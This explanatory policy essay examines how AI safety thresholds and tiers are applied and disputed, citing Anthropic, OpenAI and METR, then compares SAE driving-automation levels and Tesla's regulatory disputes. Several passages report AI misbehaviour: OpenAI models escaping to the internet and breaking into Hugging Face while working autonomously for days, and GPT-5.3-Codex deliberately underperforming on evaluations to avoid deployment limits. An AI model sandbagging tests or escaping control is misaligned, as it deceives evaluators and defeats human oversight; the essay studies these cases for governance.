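To measure how risk varies with performance or generality, researchers would need scores for many systems, records of the harm each one caused, and figures for how much people used it. The cybersecurity incidents are too few and too similar for this. They involved advanced models in hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so researchers can learn from them that access made harm possible, but not how much risk falls when a system scores lower on either axis.

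The evidence is incomplete in different ways for each kind of harm. Trials with novices can show that a model helps with a step towards a weapon, but not how many people would attempt an attack. Accident reports are useful only if they record what the system could access and whether anyone checked its work. Economists could use existing statistics to look for effects on jobs and wages, but they would also need to know which systems employers used and for what.

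Catastrophes are the hardest case because researchers cannot wait for enough of them to compare the axes. Suppose 100 advanced systems with equal and independent risks each ran for a year without a catastrophe. That record would rule out an annual risk much above 3% per system, with 95% confidence. The risk could still be one in fifty or one in a million, and a regulator would want very different duties for each.

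## Disputes over where a model falls

Whatever a tier scheme measures, some models will fall close to a boundary, and people will disagree about which tier those models belong in. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most company policies compare test results with a written description of a dangerous capability. The description may be vague, and whoever makes the decision may prefer one answer. The test result may also be wrong by chance, or the test may not bring out everything the model can do. More testing helps with only some of these problems.

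### Vague wording

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety advocates argued that the models had reached Critical, the level of cyberattack capability at which OpenAI must halt development. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about whether the models had reached that level, but promised a technical report after a review.

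OpenAI itself disclosed that the models used an unknown software flaw to reach the open internet. The dispute was over the threshold's wording, which mentions flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, but he accepted that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. Further tests could show which flaws the models can exploit, but someone would still have to decide what "of all severity levels" requires.

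A company can also end a dispute by rewriting the threshold. Anthropic did this when it changed its test for new weapons from whether a model gives significant help to whether it can replace scarce experts. The company's August risk report says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new wording is arguably easier to apply, because "significant" is vague. But when the change comes just as models approach the old threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has clarified its standard or lowered it. For a year or so after such a change, a company could publish its judgement under both wordings.

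### Measurement error

Suppose a test scores models from 0 to 100, a safety duty starts at 50, and the test has a standard error of 5 points. If errors follow a normal curve, about two thirds of scores will fall within 5 points of a model's true ability. A model with a true ability of 48 should not be subject to the duty, but about 34% of the time an error of more than 2 points, or 0.4 standard errors, will push its score above 50. A model with a true ability of 52 will score below 50 just as often, and the duty will wrongly not apply to it.

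A regulator who worries more about missing a dangerous model than about burdening a safe one can set an early-warning threshold below the line that matters. To miss only 5% of models truly at 50, the warning line has to be 1.64 standard errors lower:

50 − 1.64 × 5 = 41.8

| True ability | Chance of scoring above 50 | Chance of scoring above 41.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 36% |
| 44 | 12% | 67% |
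| 48 | 34% | 89% |
| 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 52 | 66% | 98% |

The drawback, shown in the second row, is that about two thirds of models truly at 44 would set off the warning, although they are well short of 50. Better measurement reduces these false alarms. If testers average four independent runs, the standard error halves to 2.5, the warning line can rise to 45.9, and only about 22% of models truly at 44 would set off the warning.

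Models on opposite sides of a boundary can be very close together. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity but not its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which lacked the required consistency. On the benchmark OpenAI uses for consistency, in which models attack web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be luck. The models differed more on a set of simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex in 8.

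Measurement error also affects the date on which a duty starts. If ability doubles every four months, a test that reads half the true value will register a crossing four months late, and one that reads double will register it four months early. The general rule is:

shift in date = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

A fourfold error would therefore shift the date by eight months. Slow tests cause a similar problem, because by the end of a six-month trial the newest models would be about 2.8 times as capable as the one being tested.

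### Tests that miss part of a model's ability

Averaging many runs does not help if every run misses the same skill. Suppose a model's true score is 52, but the testers' prompts fail to draw out 6 points of its ability. Its scores will centre on 46, so it will score above 50 about 21% of the time instead of 66%. It will still score above the warning line of 41.8 about 80% of the time.

One of OpenAI's simulated networks required a model to find a modified program, work out how it ran and use a flaw in it to take over a server. Earlier models succeeded only when testers gave them the necessary memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. Whether the earlier models had the dangerous capability depends on the user, because a skilled attacker could have supplied the addresses and a novice could not.

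Refusals also hide a model's ability. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 declined or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which made it look weaker than a related model that almost never did. OpenAI counts these responses as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is cautious, but it gives a model credit for refusing questions it could not have answered. Apollo Research also found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and that its written reasoning in some cases mentioned avoiding limits on its deployment.

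Tests can also exaggerate ability. OpenAI's simulated networks had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones. When the security company Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints, the model solved none. OpenAI therefore treats excellent results on its three main hacking benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for the High level.

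### The interests of whoever decides

Developers usually decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold, and they can get the answer they prefer without falsifying any results. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a model whose true score is 52 has a 65.5% chance of scoring 50 or above on each test. If the company tests the model three times and reports only the lowest score, the chance that this score is below 50 is 1 − 0.655³, or about 72%.

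A company's interests can also conflict. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic let METR review its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public. Fast progress may attract investors, and crossing a safety threshold may worry them, but a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits. Critics and evaluators have interests too. A watchdog group gets attention by alleging a breach. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models.

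### Anthropic's thresholds from 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, to some of its models. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons, and they include filters on users' requests and models' answers. Anthropic had not established that the models required these safeguards, but the models had come close to the threshold and the company chose not to wait for proof.

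When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it explained that thresholds had been hard to apply because capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

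This "zone of ambiguity" also made it harder for Anthropic to persuade governments and competitors to act. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence for its case, but it was unsure whether it had crossed one.

Anthropic gave two further reasons for the new version. The political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the protections Anthropic had in mind for later levels. It cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of protection against theft is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Instead, it set itself public but non-binding goals and promised risk reports every three to six months.

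The explanation is candid, and the measurement problem is real. That problem mainly explains why Anthropic could not say when a duty began. But Anthropic reduced what it promised to do from then on because of the disadvantages and difficulty of acting alone, which better tests would not have removed.

Outside reviewers then began to examine Anthropic's judgements. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in the February risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed. Anthropic updated its thresholds for both automated research and new weapons before publishing its August *Risk Report* (2026).

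The August report said AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the level at which Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

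METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

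The next few days brought two statements that seem to conflict:

| Date (2026) | Document | Subject | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2 | Amended securities filing | The company's rate of progress | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card | Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amended filing | The company's rate of progress | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

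Anthropic also warned investors in an October filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In a filing a week later, it added that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November 10 decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only those pages could have missed it.

### A threshold for a company's pace

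Both November statements can be true because a company can meet Anthropic's threshold either with a single model or through its rate of progress. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers and research engineers. METR (2026), which tested the model before its release, also thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. A doubling in the rate of progress depends on the company as a whole.

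The same model could speed up research at one company more than at another, depending on their computing power, staff and way of working. A company could double its pace with a model it bought from a competitor. When a company crosses a threshold for its pace, there may be no particular model to guard or withhold, so it makes sense for the duties to cover how the company does research, such as keeping records of what its AI systems do.

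The pace of progress is also harder to measure than a model's ability, because it needs a baseline. Suppose a capability index rises by 19 points in a year. If it rose by 10 points in the comparison year, progress is 1.9 times as fast. A comparison year with a rise of 8 points gives about 2.4, and one with a rise of 12 gives about 1.6. Anthropic's policy narrows the choice of baseline by comparing the current pace both with what the company would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The first still requires judgement, because nobody can observe what a company would have achieved without AI.

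The policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to bring still more acceleration. Without the first condition, a company could cross the threshold by buying more chips. Whether AI makes individual researchers twice as productive is a separate question. In an informal poll described by Brinsa, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's pace had about doubled. The figures can differ because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

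METR's estimate was uncertain. Most of the team thought that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. A threshold of two falls near the middle of the estimated ranges. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra reads the evidence and the policy as suggesting that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

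Benchmark scores also show a faster trend only after the company has done the faster research that produced it. Letting Anthropic act on what it expects is therefore sensible, but a forecast is harder to check than a test result. According to Zinner, the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

### What the redactions hid

METR had unusually good access. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and interviews with staff, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but needed Anthropic's approval to publish non-public evidence.

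METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether a finding depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and described the redacted details as commercially sensitive.

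Anthropic's safety reason for the redactions is serious, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help its competitors move faster, which the threshold is partly meant to prevent. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would redact much the same material, so readers cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Five days later Anthropic based its decision largely on what it expected from such models, so outsiders could not read the best evidence for that decision. The review was still useful because it gave readers an independent opinion and revealed that the private report considered a factor above two plausible. But readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

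### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

A dispute at OpenAI in early 2026 concerned a condition that the company said it had meant to include in its framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", which are early-warning lines on its hacking tests.

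The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had then skipped some of the safeguards its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes these as protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The charge mattered legally because under California's SB 53, which took effect in January, breaking a published framework could cost a large developer millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

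OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Based on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability.

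The Midas Project answered that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading is reasonable in the abstract, because a model that can work alone for only a few minutes has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But its reply treated two uncertain abilities inconsistently. OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but there it accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked it. OpenAI's system card describes the hacking results as suggesting "improved long-horizon autonomy". This was a reason to extend the same caution to autonomy, even though an improvement does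 not prove that the model had reached the required level.

The dispute resumed after the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan reported that the models involved had worked independently for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was clear. These models were later and more capable than the one disputed in February, so the evidence can't show that OpenAI was wrong then. But they had used this ability in a real attack within about five months of OpenAI arguing that the earlier model lacked it, which left little time to supply the missing definition.

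### Remedies and what they cost

#### Early-warning thresholds

An early-warning threshold gives a company time to prepare. If ability doubles every four months, a threshold at half the dangerous level gives about four months' warning, and one at a quarter gives about eight. Some developers will pay for safeguards too soon, but when progress is fast this expense is less wasteful than it looks, because their next models would probably have needed the same safeguards.

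OpenAI's canary thresholds set off a warning only if a model did well on three different tests, on the reasoning that severe attacks take all three skills. But each added test makes it more likely that a High model will be missed. If each test independently catches 95% of High models, only about 86% of them (0.95³) would pass all three and set off the warning.

An early-warning threshold also gives people another line to argue about, as they did with Anthropic's research threshold. A warning should therefore trigger work that a company would not much mind doing unnecessarily, such as further tests and preparing stronger security, and leave the most expensive duties for later.

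#### Acting when nobody can rule out a crossing

Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 both applied safeguards because they could not rule out that a model needed them. This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the model best and can pay for more tests. It worked well enough for Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which the company found feasible at a reasonable cost.

The rule needs a probability cutoff, since a crossing can almost never be ruled out. If a regulator thinks that missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as burdening a safe one, it should apply the duty whenever the chance that a model has crossed into the tier exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. People will disagree about the ratio, but they can at least argue about it openly.

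The rule's main drawback is that it can cover more and more models. Once models pass every quick test, a developer can no longer easily rule out a crossing, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The rule can also inconvenience users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company chose a wider safety margin on hacking requests for Claude Fable 5.1 and accepted that its filters would block some harmless ones. If the duty were to stop development, precaution would be a far greater burden, and companies would have much more reason to insist that they had ruled out a crossing.

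#### Letting an outsider decide

An outside body can decide where a model falls without the company's conflict of interest, but only if it can see the evidence. METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the data and to publish it, and it could not impose any duty. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's governance, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so. A regulator with legal powers could read confidential evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would have a similar effect in a single case.

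Having an outsider decide which tier a model belongs in takes time and expertise. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 55% during an 11-week review. The outsider would also have to apply any thresholds that are vague. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes common thresholds that third parties could verify and compare. For biological and cyber misuse, it bases them on expected harm. This would make the thresholds less vague, but estimates of expected harm are very uncertain.

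Microsoft and OpenAI's original commercial contract left it to OpenAI's board to decide when the company had reached AGI, which would have cut Microsoft off from the technology. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so a declaration of AGI no longer affects those payments. The companies could replace a disputed trigger with a date because they were mainly dividing money, but a safety duty with a fixed start date would begin regardless of how dangerous the models were by then.

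#### Duties that rise gradually

A mistake near a boundary matters less if duties increase in small steps. Suppose duties rise evenly from none at a score of 40 to the maximum at 60. A model whose true score is 48 should face 40% of the full duties. If it scores 53 by mistake, it faces 65%. With a single line at 50, the same mistake would take it from no duties to all of them. Small steps also give a company less reason to dispute a few points.

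Some duties can increase gradually with a model's capability. A regulator can ask for more hours of testing, more frequent reports or a slower release. Security is harder to scale this way, because a thief who gets past inadequate security still gets the whole model. Gradual duties also create many small boundaries for inspectors to check. And if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers may never feel obliged to stop.

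#### The case for discrete tiers

Discrete tiers are valuable largely because they have sharp boundaries. A developer can prepare for a known line, and a court can give a yes-or-no answer about whether the developer crossed it. Anthropic credits its early levels with making safeguards a requirement for launching a model, which pushed the growing company to build them faster. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a specific breach because OpenAI had named a level and listed the safeguards that went with it. It is much harder for critics to hold a company to non-binding goals.

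Sharp tiers make disputes at the boundary more intense because a small error can change all of a company's safety duties. A rule can limit those disputes by setting in advance who decides, by what date, and which tier applies in the meantime. The choice of interim tier probably matters most. If the laxer tier applies during the dispute, the company gains from delay. Applying the stricter tier gives the company a reason to produce its evidence quickly, although a company with a harmless model will have to pay for safeguards until the decision.

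## What the SAE driving-automation levels teach

Regulators have been arguing about how to classify automated cars for longer than they have about AI models. SAE International published its levels of driving automation in January 2014, and California later used them to decide which companies needed a permit to test on its roads.

### Six levels and two jobs

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, classifies driving features by how they divide two jobs between a person and a system.

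The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of operating a car in traffic. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as road type, speed and weather. The fallback is the response when the system fails or the car is about to leave those conditions. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or system brings the car to a stable stop.

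| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | Person, when asked | Limited |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited |
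| 5: Full | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could manage |

The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for the law. A Level 2 feature can steer and brake along a motorway for an hour, but it recognises only some of the things that could go wrong, so the person must watch the road throughout and is still the driver. With a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, the person may stop watching. If the car reaches a crash scene it can't handle, it signals the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 feature must handle such problems without the person's help, for example by parking on the hard shoulder and calling for assistance.

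Levels apply to features, and one car can have features at several levels. It might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment depends on which feature is on.

Two cars can also behave alike on the street but be at different levels. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, describes a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car is at Level 3 if someone in a control room steers it around the obstacle with a joystick, and at Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car steers itself.

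SAE International's April 2021 edition is still current. Its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is under review. ISO/SAE began work on a successor in August 2023, which is still a draft.

### Why J3016 makes an awkward trigger

J3016 imposes no requirements (section 8.1). SAE International gives the example of a feature that occasionally needs a remote person to perform the fallback. This feature is not Level 4, but that doesn't mean it is unsafe or breaks a rule.

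Levels are "Assigned, Rather than Measured" (8.2). No set of tests can conclusively identify a feature's level, because the level describes what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A Level 5 feature stays at Level 5 even if it meets one road it can't handle. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature still has the role of taking over when asked. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it.

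The level numbers are names, not ranks (8.3). Level 4 is not supposed to be better or more sophisticated than Level 2, and there are no fractional levels. A Level 3 feature that can nearly always stop safely by itself is still Level 3, not a "partial" Level 4. In practice, it is hard to treat the numbers as mere names because the system takes on more of the driving as they rise. Buyers may take a higher number to mean a better car, and legislators a riskier one.

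Levels are also mutually exclusive (8.4). A feature that drives in dense motorway traffic cannot be both Level 3 and Level 4, because either it can reach a safe stop by itself whenever necessary or it sometimes relies on a person.

Finally, the scale combines two separate axes (section 6): the division of work between person and system, and the conditions in which the system works. Airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades on fixed tracks closed to other traffic. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build, although its level is lower. A manufacturer therefore has to give both the level and the operational design domain to describe a feature accurately. A law that used the level alone could put the shuttle under stricter duties than the car.

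### Tesla and Level 2

In October 2020 Tesla released a beta version of Full Self-Driving to selected customers. The software steers, brakes and turns on city streets while the driver watches. California required companies to get a permit before testing vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the feature was Level 2, which put it outside that requirement.

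In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, Widen and Koopman (2021) argued that Tesla's software was already capable of Level 3 or 4. If so, Tesla's use of customers as test drivers was unlawful. They pointed out that Tesla's own classification spared it stricter oversight.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, reached a similar conclusion from what Tesla was trying to build. In Robohub's *California's AV testing rules apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2022), Smith distinguishes the level a developer thinks its system can achieve now (functional) from the level it hopes the system will eventually achieve (aspirational). He agreed with Tesla that Full Self-Driving was functionally a driver-assistance feature. But the name implied a more ambitious goal, and "beta" meant that Tesla was still working towards it. Tesla also told customers to watch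 the road and be ready to take over, which is what California requires of test drivers.

Smith mainly argued that the testing rules have to cover unfinished systems. If a human supervisor were enough to make a prototype count as Level 2, no company would need a permit to test with a driver, even though the law provides for such testing.

Tesla had set out its answer in letters to the DMV in late 2020, which the transparency group PlainSite later published. The company listed things the software might not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, and said it expected the final version of the city-streets feature to remain at Level 2. Wendling's account of the standard partly supports this answer. In the SAE International interview, she rejects the idea that a system can perform the complete driving task but still need an attentive driver because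 "sometimes it screws up".

J3016 could not settle the dispute, because Smith and Tesla broadly agreed about how the car behaved but disagreed about what Tesla intended. As evidence of intent, Tesla could cite its letters and Smith the product's name. Smith has the better argument about the purpose of the testing law. But many carmakers hope to sell self-driving cars one day, and a regulator could not reasonably treat all their lane-keeping features as prototypes. It would need evidence that a particular product is a step towards that goal.

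#### A case about names

In January 2022 the California DMV told a state senator that it was reconsidering its view of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. But the case it later won was about advertising. The agency's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that Tesla had broken the law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly.

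The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days, but the DMV reduced the penalties and gave the company 60 days to stop using "Autopilot". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla did so and avoided a suspension.

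To win, the DMV argued that Tesla's cars were not autonomous. Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* quotes the DMV's position that the cars "cannot now, operate as autonomous vehicles". Webull reports that one of Tesla's lawyers said much the same at the hearing. Both sides therefore agreed on what the cars could do, and the case did not settle whether Tesla should have had a testing permit.

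The name has since caused trouble in Europe too. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla gave it up there to help get the system approved. Tesla now calls the European version "Tesla Assisted Driving" but still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

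### California's new definition

California adopted new rules in April 2026 that address much of Smith's argument. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5. The classification stays the same even if a person monitors the vehicle and is ready to take over. The DMV can use any relevant information to classify a vehicle, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* lists demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other regulators, and media sources as examples.

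The rules still use SAE's definitions, but the manufacturer no longer makes the final decision on whether a vehicle meets them. This should make it harder for a company to describe a product one way to customers and another way to the regulator. It also leaves the DMV a lot of discretion. A video can show what a car did on one trip but is weak evidence of what the car's designers intended.

The new definition may not cover Full Self-Driving. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) still described it as Level 2 in August. The DMV could argue that Tesla designed the software with the goal of driving unsupervised, and Tesla could reply that the version it sells is designed to be used under supervision.

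The duties for covered vehicles are substantial. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a safety case.

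In California, a company testing cars without a driver can need a new review when operating conditions change, even if the cars' SAE level stays the same. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* lists the changes for which the company must apply to modify its permit, including a different level, a new type of road, a new area, different hours and a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher.

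### Duties on both sides of the line

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, began collecting crash reports without first settling disputes over Level 2. In June 2021 it ordered manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 feature or a more automated system had been on at any point in the previous 30 seconds. A June 2025 amendment relaxed the duty for Level 2, so that manufacturers no longer had to report, for example, a crash after which the car only had to be towed away.

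Because the reports cover both sides of the line, a company's choice of label matters less. But they include only the number of crashes, not the miles driven with the feature on. If one company has 50 crashes over 100 million miles and another has 10 over 5 million, the second has four times the crash rate, but a regulator with only the counts would investigate the first company first.

A sharp line also gives companies a reason to add features just below it. Suppliers have begun advertising features as "Level 2+" when they do more than ordinary Level 2 but still need a supervising driver. Wendling told SAE International that there is "no such thing". She is right under J3016, but the label describes a difference the standard leaves out. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is starting an early-access programme for point-to-point driver assistance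 in some Californian cities this December. If the driver has to supervise throughout, this feature is at the same level as one that only keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance on a motorway.

Better Level 2 features could make supervision worse, since a driver who has not intervened for months has much less reason to keep watching than one who has to intervene every few miles. The level does not change as the driver's attention fades, because J3016 assigns levels by the driver's intended role.

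### Two alternatives

*Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), a proposal on Philip Koopman's blog, accuses the car industry of gaming regulation in two ways. Companies promote J3016 as a basis for safety rules although it is not a safety standard, and they use the "Level 2 loophole" to put test vehicles on the road without oversight. The proposal would leave ordinary products similar to cruise control under existing rules and regulate test vehicles under J3018, SAE's guidance on safe road testing.

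Koopman has also proposed replacing the levels with four operating modes based on what the person has to do. In driver assistance, the person drives with some help. In supervised automation, the car handles steering and speed while the person watches the road. In autonomous operation, the person has no responsibility for driving safely. The fourth mode, vehicle testing, needs a trained safety driver.

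The testing mode directly addresses unfinished systems, because a prototype needs a trained supervisor whatever level it might eventually reach. But somebody still has to decide whether a product is a prototype, and Smith noted in Robohub that beta releases and software updates are blurring the line between testing and deployment.

#### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses its own legal test instead of SAE levels. A vehicle passes if its maker designed or adapted it so that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government assesses this for the places and circumstances where the feature is meant to work.

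Passing the test does not change who is responsible unless the government also authorises the vehicle and a company takes responsibility for how it drives. Some authorised features need a "user-in-charge", a person who can take over when the vehicle signals them to. While the feature is driving, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, but still has duties such as insuring it. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself.

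The Act follows a joint report published in January 2022 by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. They treated the SAE levels as technical vocabulary, but the law needed a clear line between helping a driver and replacing one. Level 3 was particularly difficult because, under J3016, the person is expected to notice some obvious failures, such as a broken suspension, even if the car gives no warning. The Commissions did not think the law could rely on someone to do this after telling them they could stop watching the road, so they tied the duty to take over to a clear request from the vehicle.

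| Scheme | What determines the class | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| J3016 | Intended division of the driving | Manufacturer | Nothing by itself |
| California, 2026 | Capable of Levels 3 to 5, or designed with that goal | DMV | Permits, a safety case and reporting |
| Koopman's modes | What the person has to do, and whether the vehicle is being tested | The law that adopts them | Different duties for drivers and companies |
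| UK Act | Intended to travel autonomously, and able to do so safely and legally | Government | With authorisation, the company is responsible for the driving |

California's definition uses "or" where the British test uses "and", because the two rules have different purposes. California is deciding who needs a permit, so it has good reason to include systems that do not work yet. Britain is deciding when a person can stop being responsible for the driving, so it is not enough that a system is intended to drive itself. An unfinished self-driving system would therefore count as an autonomous vehicle in California but fail the British test. In June 2025 the British government said it aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027, so the test has had little use in contested cases.

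### What the levels did well

Morris and colleagues modelled their Levels of AGI partly on the SAE levels, which they credit with allowing clear discussion of policy and progress in self-driving cars. There is good evidence for this. Before people shared a vocabulary, "self-driving" could mean a car with no driver or one that only stayed in its lane. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report published for the standard's tenth anniversary, credits J3016 with establishing common terms and later recognising the human roles in automated driving. Wendling defends the standard by saying that people could not even argue about it without the language it gave them.

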